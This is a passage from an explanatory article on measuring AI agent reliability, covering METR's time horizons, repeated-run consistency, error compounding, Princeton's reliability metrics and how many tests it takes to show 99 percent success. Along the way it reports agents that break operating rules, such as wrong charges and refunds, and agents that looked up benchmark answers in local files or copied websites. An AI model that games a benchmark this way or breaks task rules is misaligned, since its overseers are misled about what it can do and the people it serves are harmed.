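Random errors in the human times also matter, because they flatten the curve. If METR overestimates how long some easy tasks take and underestimates some hard ones, the "short" tasks will include a few hard ones. Barry estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this correction lowered the logistic 50% horizon by 36 percent and raised the 80% horizon by 9 percent.

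Barry gives 50% and 80% horizons for four of the curves, before and after the correction. Each pair of horizons determines the rest of its curve, including the 99% horizon. The figures below are illustrative and calculated from those horizons. Neither Barry nor METR has published them.

| Curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | Implied 99% horizon, uncorrected | Corrected for noisy human times |
|---|---|---|
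| Weibull | 8 s | 40 s |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 11 s | 1 min |
| METR's logistic | 19 s | 1 min 10 s |
| Logistic with a shared slope | 2 min | 2 min |

The correction shrinks the spread from a factor of 16 to 3. One or two minutes is therefore a better guess for this model than ten minutes or ten seconds, but still a weak one. Barry warns against relying on the correction, because adding a similar amount of noise sometimes left the median horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. All four curves also rely on the assumption that success keeps rising smoothly as tasks become very short.

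That assumption may be wrong in either direction. Some agents may have a minimum failure rate however short the task, such as one failure in fifty from misread instructions or crashed tools. Such an agent has no 99 percent horizon. Barry's 99.5 percent ceiling was a rough allowance for this, inspired by research in which people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks.

The same research suggests that shallow Weibull curves can underestimate success on short tasks. With a k of 0.37 and a median horizon of 1.5 hours, METR's contractors would fail about 5 percent of five-second tasks and reach 99 percent success only on tasks shorter than a tenth of a second. People are plainly more reliable than that, so a k estimated from tasks of minutes and hours poorly predicts success on tasks of seconds, at least for people.

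### Typical tasks and random tasks

Even the 80% horizon depends on the choice of tasks. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalyzed METR's results with item response theory, the method exam boards use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. This method allows two tasks that take people equally long to differ in how hard they are for AI. A sizable share of the tasks were as hard for the AI models as an average task 22 times as long.

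An agent's success rate on a typical task, meaning one of average difficulty for its length, can differ from its success rate on a task picked at random. Suppose an agent completes typical one-hour tasks 80 percent of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that a third of one-hour tasks are typical, a third have odds ten times better, and a third have odds ten times worse. The agent then succeeds on 98 percent of the easy tasks and 29 percent of the hard ones. Its average across all three groups is 69 percent, because its success rate is 18 points higher on the easy tasks than on typical ones but 51 points lower on the hard ones. If its rate on typical tasks were 50 percent, these differences would cancel and the average would also be 50 percent.

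For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on typical tasks and 48 seconds on random ones. METR's figure was 15 minutes. Moss argued that METR measured typical tasks and so overstated what agents can do by roughly a factor of ten. An employer who gives agents whatever work comes up needs the figure for random tasks.

A member of METR's team replied under the post that the method comes closer to measuring random tasks. METR fits its curve to every run on every task of a given length, including the hard ones, and never calculates an average difficulty for that length, so the spread in difficulty already flattens the curve. Moss conceded that it was wrong to call METR's figure typical, but was not sure it matched the random kind either.

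METR's reply is right about what its method averages over, but it does not explain why the estimates differ so much. For the latest AI model in Moss's data, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, while Moss estimated about 5 minutes for random tasks. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model, also for random tasks, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the difference from Moss's results came from the treatment of human times. Moss's statistical model included tasks for which METR has only an estimate of the human time, and it counted errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty. Moss replied that modeling the human times properly would make the results depend heavily on prior assumptions, and that 80% horizons already did.

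Two careful analyses of much the same runs thus give horizons that differ more than tenfold at 80 percent, a level for which METR does publish figures. At 99 percent, the hardest few tasks of each length matter even more. A team that can identify those tasks in advance and assign them to people could therefore do better than any of these horizons suggest.

To account for the uneven relationship between human time and difficulty, Nguyen and Fithian replaced the logistic curve's straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and used the same spline for every agent. Their fuller model also lets difficulty vary between tasks of the same length and averages over that variation, so its success rates are for a random task of a given length. Both versions predicted held-out results better than a shared-slope logistic on every measure they report.

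Most of the improvement was for older agents with median horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest agents, the spline and the logistic nearly coincide, so the spline doesn't determine their 99% horizons. But it does show that those horizons would be unstable, because tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. An agent that succeeds on slightly more than 99 percent of tasks throughout that range has a 99% horizon of at least half an hour, while one that succeeds on slightly less has a horizon below two minutes. The two would be nearly indistinguishable in use. For short tasks, it makes more sense to measure the share an agent fails than the exact length at which it reaches 99 percent.

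### Hazard across tasks and hazard within a run

Even when k is below 1, METR's data can't show that an agent that has got through the first hour of a long run is less likely to fail in the second. The one-hour and two-hour tasks are different tasks, and the data record only whether each run succeeded, not when a failed run went wrong.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling hazard even when the risk on each task is constant. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a constant 1 percent risk of failure per hour and the other half a constant 50 percent risk. The agent completes 74.5 percent of one-hour tasks, 49.1 percent of five-hour tasks and 47.9 percent of six-hour tasks. Read as a single survival curve, these rates imply a 25 percent chance of failing in the first hour and less than 3 percent in the sixth. The apparent risk falls because the agent has already failed nearly all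 the hard tasks by then, so nearly all the remaining successes are on easy ones. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote in 2025, before Hamilton's estimates appeared.

METR's data include both tasks that an agent always completes and tasks that it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third and has mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that when one agent attempted the same task repeatedly, its runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases. The figure would be about 60 percent if task length alone determined the chance of success and runs were independent.

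Zhao developed Ord's footnote into a proof that any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less can arise from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or from tasks whose hazard rises during the run. For example, a curve with a slope (β) of 0.8 fits a within-run k of 0.8, 1 or 2 equally well, given the right mix of difficulties. A slope of 1 or less means that the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the median, which is true for nine of ten leading models on METR's current suite. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and varying difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, lower than the agents' usual value.

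Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant within a run, an agent should succeed on both of two runs of a one-hour task about as often as on one run of a two-hour task, because the total exposure is the same. If the hazard rises during a run, the agent will succeed on both short runs more often than on the long one, because the hazard resets when the second run starts.

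Zhao found the second pattern for most leading models. For Claude Opus 4.6, two successes in a row on a one-hour task were about as likely as one success on an 87-minute task, which corresponds to a within-run k of about 1.9. On the current suite, the 95% interval for k was entirely above 1 for nine of ten leading models. An anonymous paper that Zhao cites used the same kind of data and also found values above 1 after correcting for differences in difficulty. But when Zhao kept only the tasks with a measured human time, the interval was not entirely above 1 for any of the ten models.

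Interpreting these results as a rising hazard also assumes that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested that assumption with arithmetic. Each prompt gave a model a starting number and two lists, and at each step the model had to multiply by an entry from one list and add an entry from the other. The 24-step problems were the first halves of the 48-step problems. The open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Another open model, gpt-oss-20b, got the first 48 steps right 32 percentage points less often when the problem continued to step 96 than when it ended at step 48.

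The same steps became harder as part of a longer problem. The longer lists in the prompt accounted for most of the effect for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a new problem, starting from the correct intermediate number, its error rate returned to that of a short problem. These were arithmetic exercises without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. Still, the experiment shows that long tasks can be harder from the start, so an agent's success rate could drop steeply with task length even if its risk of failing never rises during a run.

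This matters little for choosing which tasks to hand over, since the curve across tasks gives the success rate at each length whatever the cause. It matters more for deciding when to check on a run, which depends on when failures happen. Zhao proposes that benchmarks record whether each run is still correct at checkpoints fixed in advance, and include tasks of different lengths with the same opening steps. METR's data have neither of these features, so a k of 0.6 is no reason to watch an agent less closely after its first hour.

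## Why does an agent fail a task it can do?

An agent can reach a 50 percent success rate in two ways. It may solve half of its tasks every time and never solve the rest, so all its failures come from differences between tasks. Or it may have an even chance of solving every task on each run, so all its failures come from chance differences between runs.

Real agents fall somewhere in between. In METR's tests, which ran each task six times, GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third of the tasks, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. Six successes don't prove that an agent will always succeed at a task, since an agent with a 90 percent chance of success on each run would succeed in all six 53 percent of the time.

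If an agent never solves a task, a supervisor wastes time by having it try again and should give the task to a person or a better agent. If the agent sometimes solves it, another attempt may well work, but one success doesn't guarantee that the next attempt will succeed.

Researchers measure an agent's consistency with pass^k, the probability that it succeeds in all of k runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. For k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

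Suppose GPT-5 has a 50 percent chance of completing each task in the mixed third. In five runs, it would succeed every time on all tasks in the reliable third, none in the impossible third and, on average, 1 in 32 in the mixed third, for a pass^5 of 34 percent. If it had a 50 percent chance on every task instead, its overall success rate would still be 50 percent, but its pass^5 would be only 3 percent. Someone who learned which tasks are in the reliable third could safely hand them over, but an agent with a 50 percent chance on every task would have no reliable tasks.

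Test results also show this mixture. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites customer-service tests in which OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 61 percent of single runs and had a 25 percent chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task (pass^8). If its chance of success had been the same on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2 percent.

*ORAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources. An agent built from the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the coding tool Claude Code attempted each task three times:

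| Tasks | Average success rate | At least one success in three | Three successes in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 easy | 40% | 56% | 22% |
| 41 medium | 28% | 44% | 15% |
| 34 hard | 14% | 32% | 3% |

The agent solved 11 of the hard tasks at least once, but it solved only one of them on every attempt.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) makes the same distinction more formally. It splits a model's error into bias, meaning how far its typical answer is from the right one, and variance, meaning how much its answers scatter. The share of error that comes from variance is the model's "error-incoherence".

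An agent's runs of the same task tend to diverge early. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. The agents usually called the same tools in the same order but filled in the details differently. Success was linked to the choice and order of tools and had little to do with those details. Clearer task descriptions improved consistency more than switching models did.

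### Errors over many steps

Chance failures become more likely as a task needs more steps. If an agent must get every step right and has probability p of getting each one right, it completes n steps with probability p^n. An agent that succeeds at 99 percent of steps completes a 100-step task only 37 percent of the time. To complete the task 99 percent of the time, it must succeed at 99.99 percent of steps, or make one error in 10,000 steps.

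Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this formula around. The number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate s is ln(s)/ln(p), which gives these values:

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed 50% of the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

This is Ord's constant hazard rate, measured per step instead of per minute, so the two horizons again differ by a factor of about 70. Sinha and colleagues use the formula to argue, optimistically, that raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent makes the tasks a model can complete ten times as long, even though the gain looks tiny on a benchmark of single steps.

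Agents often recover from their errors, but the formula treats any error as a failed task. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,403 errors, such as typing into the wrong field, in 1,259 runs. The agents fixed 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. They recovered from 55 percent of errors on desktop tasks (46 to 66 percent, depending on the model) and 33 percent on web tasks. The web records had no screenshots, which may have made some recoveries harder to confirm.

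Smaller models recover from their errors less often. In a preliminary experiment for *ReflectPO* (2026), the open model Qwen3-8B made errors in 79 percent of runs on one set of tool-use tasks and 96 percent on another. It later corrected about 19 percent of the faulty steps.

An illustrative calculation shows how much recovery helps. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1 percent of steps and repairs a fixed share of its errors, so that only the unrepaired ones count. The 19, 33 and 55 percent rows use the recovery rates above:

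| Share of errors repaired | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 37% |
| 19% | 44% |
| 33% | 51% |
| 55% | 64% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

Recovering from half of all errors helps an agent a lot when the target is 50 percent success but little when the target is 99 percent, because it would then have to repair 99 of every 100.

The step formula is therefore most misleading where an agent can notice its errors and undo them. A coding agent that sees a test fail can edit the code and run the test again. The formula is more accurate when the agent gets no sign that something went wrong, or when it can't reverse an action, such as sending an email.

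It is unclear whether agents will get better at noticing silent errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, cites a well-known finding that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. The survey also discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are especially hard to find through self-review. If so, recovery rates could fall as models improve.

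### Whether one mistake leads to another

The step formula also assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a task. Sinha and colleagues tested this with an exercise that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the exercise went on.

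To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. When all the earlier answers were right, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest it happens because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more. Very large models were nearly perfect after 100 correct turns, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

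"Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, largely avoided the problem. At turn 100, the thinking versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

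Adding numbers, unlike most agent work, has only one correct route, and the researchers' measure gave no credit for correcting a mistake. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic test of Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The model succeeded in 40 percent of the runs that had no failed actions, and in 7 percent of those where failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40 percent of the record.

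Hard tasks cause both more errors and more failures, so the errors themselves probably don't account for most of that difference. Wang and colleagues therefore paused runs partway through and inserted failed actions that left the simulated house unchanged. Inserting three failed actions lowered the success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points, but inserting the same amount of neutral text lowered it by nearly 6. Across all versions of the test, failed actions lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did. In this setting, past mistakes made later failure more likely, but by far less than a simple comparison of runs suggests.

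The effects are larger when a model faces the same question again. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into conversations, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about 38 percent worse on mathematics and 40 percent worse on coding. But repeating an old answer is different from making a new mistake at the next step, so these figures don't apply directly to long tasks.

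Small models often copy failed actions too. When the six models in *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) saw a failed tool call that they had never produced before, they repeated it word for word in 19 percent of cases. Most of the effect came from having the text of the call in context, and the content of the error message mattered much less.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, had to count the records it had processed in a 400-step bookkeeping exercise. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of the model's earlier answers so that the count was ten too high, and in all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number. When each later message began with the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps.

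An outside correction can therefore stop an error from spreading, but deleting the error from the agent's record may not. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), later accuracy fell more when earlier answers were made wrong than it rose when they were corrected. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that deletion hurts when the error's effects remain outside the record. For example, if an agent has overwritten a file, removing that step from its record leaves the file overwritten and the agent unaware of it.

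These experiments mostly used small open models, often with thinking turned off. They show that self-conditioning is real, but not how much it contributes to the failures of the best current agents.

### Success on longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues studied how success changes with task length. They wrote 396 tasks in three fields (software engineering, web research and document processing) and sorted them into four groups by how long they would take a person. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two setups, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. In the standard setup, the average success rate fell with length and then levelled off:

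| Human time | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% |

How much scores fell on longer tasks depended heavily on the type of work. On a measure that gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, software engineering scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, so they give an agent few chances to go wrong.

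Success on short tasks was also a poor guide to success on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, at 95 percent, but fell to 67 percent on the longest. DeepSeek V3 fell from 93 to 80 percent.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than the step formula predicts, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. Their evidence is weak. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8 percent of the shortest tasks and 22 percent of those in the 30-to-120-minute group. If tasks in the longer group were four times as long, the formula would predict 33 percent. But measured in human time, every task in that group is at least six times as long as any in the shortest group. A factor of six gives a prediction of 19 percent, slightly below the actual result, and a larger factor gives a lower one.

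The researchers also find that strong models become more variable on long tasks, and they treat this as a sign of capability. Their measure captures variation between tasks, not between repeated runs, and it mostly follows from the success rates. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50 percent. As DeepSeek V3's success rate fell from 93 percent on the two shorter groups to 83 percent on the two longer ones, p(1 − p) grew by a factor of 2.2, while the researchers' measure grew by a factor of 2.5.

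They also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent loses track of the task and starts using its tools chaotically. DeepSeek V3 was one of the best models but had the highest meltdown rate, 19 percent of runs on the longest tasks. The researchers think that strong models attempt more ambitious plans and sometimes lose control of them. Their detector flags a wide mix of tools used within a few steps, so it may mistake legitimate exploration for a meltdown, and it would miss an agent that keeps calling the same tool.

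In the second setup, agents had a notepad for recording what they learned. It didn't clearly help any of the ten models on long tasks, and the researchers judged that it hurt six. They attribute this to the extra steps and text that the notepad required. Extra text also did harm in the experiments by Serval and by Wang and colleagues, even when it contained no errors.

### Reworded instructions and broken tools

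An agent may also fail a task it can do because the conditions around the task have changed. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested this on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping. Two models from 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, attempted each task twice under each set of conditions, for a total of 1,280 runs.

Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9 to 88.1 percent when Gupta reworded the instructions, added irrelevant details or inserted corrections. It fell to 84 percent when Gupta also simulated tool failures. A simple agent that alternated between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 tool failures, while a more complex one that also reflected on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52.

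The study is too small to support precise conclusions. For travel booking, Gupta reports a success rate of 87.5 percent and a pass^2 of 75 percent, and a single failure in eight runs would produce both figures. Gupta also writes that single-run success rates overstate reliability by 20 to 40 percent, but the reported results don't show a gap that large.

### Princeton's twelve metrics

The broadest study of agent reliability comes from Princeton University. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power define reliability and adapted their ideas to agents. They arrived at twelve metrics in four groups, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best:

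| Group | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | The average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate in repeated runs |
| | Action types | How similar the mix of actions is from run to run |
| | Action order | How similar the sequence of actions is |
| | Resources | How steady costs, time and tool use are |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with tool failures, divided by the normal rate |
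| | Environment | Success rate with changed data formats and tool interfaces, divided by the normal rate |
| | Instructions | Success rate with reworded instructions, divided by the normal rate |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a successful run has higher stated confidence than a failed one |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
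| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rules |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the violations that occur |

If an agent followed METR's split, always solving a third of its tasks, never solving another third, and sometimes solving the rest, and had a 50% chance of success on each task in that last group, its outcome consistency would be 0.67. This is the average of a score of 1 on each task it always or never solves and 0 on each task it sometimes solves.

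The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. The researchers report safety separately, because including it in the average would give a good score to an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

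Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness where they could, but results still varied, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change a model's choice of words. In further runs, they reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20 percent of the time. After each agent finished, they also asked it how confident it was, and they used a language model to check for rule violations.

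They found that accuracy, their term for average success rate, had risen much faster than reliability. Over two years of releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents handled broken tools well but often did worse when instructions were reworded. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to approach a task. The agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but in a different order, whereas *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* found that the order was stable too.

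The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, these four models were clearly more accurate than earlier models. But on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8.

### Confidence and severity

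Metrics for confidence and harm may be the most useful for oversight. Calibration and discrimination, two measures of confidence, are easy to confuse. An agent that succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and always reports 80 percent confidence is calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone find the failures, and its discrimination score would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

Recent models are much better calibrated than older ones. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse than earlier ones. On the dashboard, discrimination ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, so even for the best agent, a failed run would have higher stated confidence than a successful one about a quarter of the time.

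The Brier scores are also less impressive than they look. The three most accurate agents on the dashboard succeed on 79 to 80 percent of tasks and have Brier scores of 0.80 or 0.81. If each had stated its own average success rate for every task, it would have received a better score, about 0.84. Their confidence was therefore a worse guide to which tasks had gone wrong than having no information about the individual task.

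The safety score is 1 minus the product of how often an agent breaks a rule and how severe the violations are. Princeton's *Methodology* page gives a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 2 percent of tasks, always with low severity, scores 1 − 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.995. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in one task out of 200 gets the same score.

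That equivalence is hard to defend if the severe violation is deleting a company's database, which can cost thousands of times as much as a minor slip. The separate frequency and severity metrics are more informative than their product. In the τ-bench tests, the newest models broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem.

### Objections to the metrics

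The researchers corrected their outcome-consistency metric after publishing a first version. The original formula gave a task zero whenever its runs disagreed, even if four out of five succeeded. In *New Paper*, a blog post about that version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported consistency scores of 30 to 75 percent. Those figures are best read as the share of tasks on which all five runs succeeded or all five failed. Under the new formula, a task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36, and the dashboard's scores range from 0.55 to 0.87.

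The new formula also has a weakness. It gives a task with a 50% chance of success an average score of 0.2 instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, and sometimes all five have the same result.

They also fixed problems with GAIA. Agents had been able to find the answers in a file on their own computer or on websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. An agent that looks up answers can appear both more accurate and more consistent than it is.

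A more serious problem with outcome consistency is that an agent can score well by failing every time. The least accurate agent on the dashboard succeeds on 17 percent of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80. Another succeeds on 50 percent and scores 0.55. The second agent is more useful, and its consistency is lower partly because it can do more tasks some of the time. Outcome consistency therefore depends on accuracy, although the researchers describe their metrics as independent of it.

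How much less reliability improves than accuracy also depends on how improvement is measured. From the lowest-ranked agent on the dashboard to the highest, accuracy rises from 17 to 75 percent, while reliability rises only from 0.69 to 0.87. But reliability starts higher, so it has less room to rise. The failure rate falls by 70 percent, and the gap between reliability and a perfect score of 1 falls by 58 percent. Reliability still improves less by this measure, but the difference is smaller.

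The researchers acknowledge other limits. They used only two benchmarks and one agent setup for each, their safety judge was itself a language model, and another team might reasonably choose different metrics or weights. Consistency also isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time isn't very useful.

They also agree that an agent with 100 percent accuracy would automatically be reliable, but current agents are far from that level. Two agents with the same accuracy can still differ greatly in reliability if one always fails on the same known tasks and the other fails unpredictably.

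In the blog post, they estimate that unpredictable failures would matter for high-stakes autonomous work until accuracy reached 99.9 to 99.999 percent. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. They expect going from 99 to 99.9 percent to be about as hard as going from 90 to 99, so they don't believe the straight-line projection from their own data, which would reach perfect reliability in about three years.

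## How many tests does it take to show 99 percent reliability?

An agent must succeed in 299 independent runs without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its success rate is at least 99 percent. To show 99.9 percent, it needs about 3,000. Many teams could afford that many runs. It is harder to find several hundred tasks that differ enough from each other, and to score them with almost no mistakes.

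The number 299 comes from a short calculation. If an agent's true success rate is 99 percent, its chance of succeeding in n independent runs in a row is 0.99^n, which first drops below 5 percent at n = 299. A worse agent has an even smaller chance. "95 percent confidence" means only that such a clean record would be a surprising result for any agent below 99 percent. For a success rate R and a confidence level C, the number of runs is:

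n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At 95 percent confidence, this is close to 3 divided by the failure rate. Every failure during the test raises the number of runs:

| Success rate to show | Runs with no failures | Runs with one failure | Runs with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

An agent also has to be much better than 99 percent reliable to have a good chance of passing. With a true success rate of 99.5 percent, it would get through 299 runs without a failure only 22 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, it would pass that test 74 percent of the time, or 92 percent of the time if the test had 473 runs and allowed one failure.

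### Repeated runs of the same task

Repeated runs of one task tend to end the same way, so a second success on that task adds little information. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if the agent has the same chance of success on every task, and 1 if all runs of any given task end the same way.

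If an agent runs each task m times and the outcomes of runs on the same task have correlation ρ, then N total runs provide as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) runs on separate tasks. With six runs on each of 50 tasks and a correlation of 0.8, the 300 runs are equivalent to 300 / 5, or 60, runs on separate tasks. Running each task once would give 50, so the other 250 runs add the equivalent of only ten. Sixty runs on separate tasks without a failure are enough to show 95 percent reliability but far too few to show 99 percent.

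Suppose an agent always fails 2 percent of tasks and always completes the rest. A random sample of 50 tasks has a 36 percent chance of containing none that it fails. In that case, the agent will succeed in every run, however many times it attempts each task.

Measured correlations are often high. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents 64 times on each question of the GAIA benchmark and found values from 0.30 to 0.77. The lowest was for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, where it succeeded 6.6 percent of the time. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always completed a third of the tasks, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest. These results imply a correlation of 0.67 if it had an even chance on each task in the last group.

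*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a small coding agent, which attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and had mixed results on 35. Its overall success rate was about 20 percent. For one session of 512 runs, the uncertainty depends on what the result is meant to predict:

| Question about the 512 runs | Standard error |
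|---|---|
| How much would the success rate vary if the agent repeated the same tasks? | 1.0 point |
| What does the usual formula for independent runs give? | 1.75 points |
| How far could the success rate on new tasks of this kind differ? (calculated) | 3.0 points |

The usual formula thus gives a confidence interval that is too wide for a repeat of the same benchmark and too narrow for new questions. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend this formula. With 64 runs per question and a correlation of 0.77, its interval for new questions would be about seven times too narrow.

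Their advice to spread a fixed number of runs over more tasks, with fewer runs of each, is sounder. In their example, spreading 400 runs over 100 tasks instead of 10 lowers the standard error by 68 percent. Running each of 400 tasks once would cut the remaining error almost in half.

### Why METR does not publish a 99% horizon

According to METR, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, the same number the zero-failure rule gives. If the tasks are too similar, the suite may miss the type of task that the agent would fail in actual use.

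METR's current suite has 228 tasks across all lengths. Ten bands, each covering one doubling of length from one minute to about 17 hours, would need 3,000 tasks at 300 per band. Timing one successful human attempt at each of 300 eight-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours, nearly as long as all the human attempts in METR's original study combined.

The scoring would also have to be nearly perfect, and METR says that far fewer than 1 percent of tasks should contain errors. If 2 percent of tasks at every length were broken, so that even a correct solution counted as a failure, a perfect agent would score 98 percent at every length. No agent could reach 99 percent on even the shortest tasks, so every agent would have a 99% horizon of zero.

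Even if only 0.5 percent of the tasks are broken, they use up half of the failures that a 99 percent standard allows. For an agent whose failure rate on short tasks grows as task length to the power 0.6, as in the earlier worked example, this would cut the measured 99 percent horizon to about a third of its true value.

People can catch many of these errors by reviewing every failure, since an agent near 99 percent fails only about three times in 300 runs. Wrong outputs that the scorer accepts are harder to find because they are mixed in with almost 300 successes. If a scorer misses half of all failures, 299 runs with no recorded failure show only that the success rate is at least 98 percent, and showing 99 percent takes 598 such runs. Existing benchmarks can be far from the required accuracy. For example, nearly half of the airline tasks in τ-bench had known errors.

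### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers of safety-critical software faced the same problem decades ago, with much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such software would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. They calculated that testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and that testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years.

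Fixing bugs during testing doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli assumed that six experimental programs would keep improving at the same pace as bugs were removed. Even then, finding the last bug before the programs met the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, leaving the rarer ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

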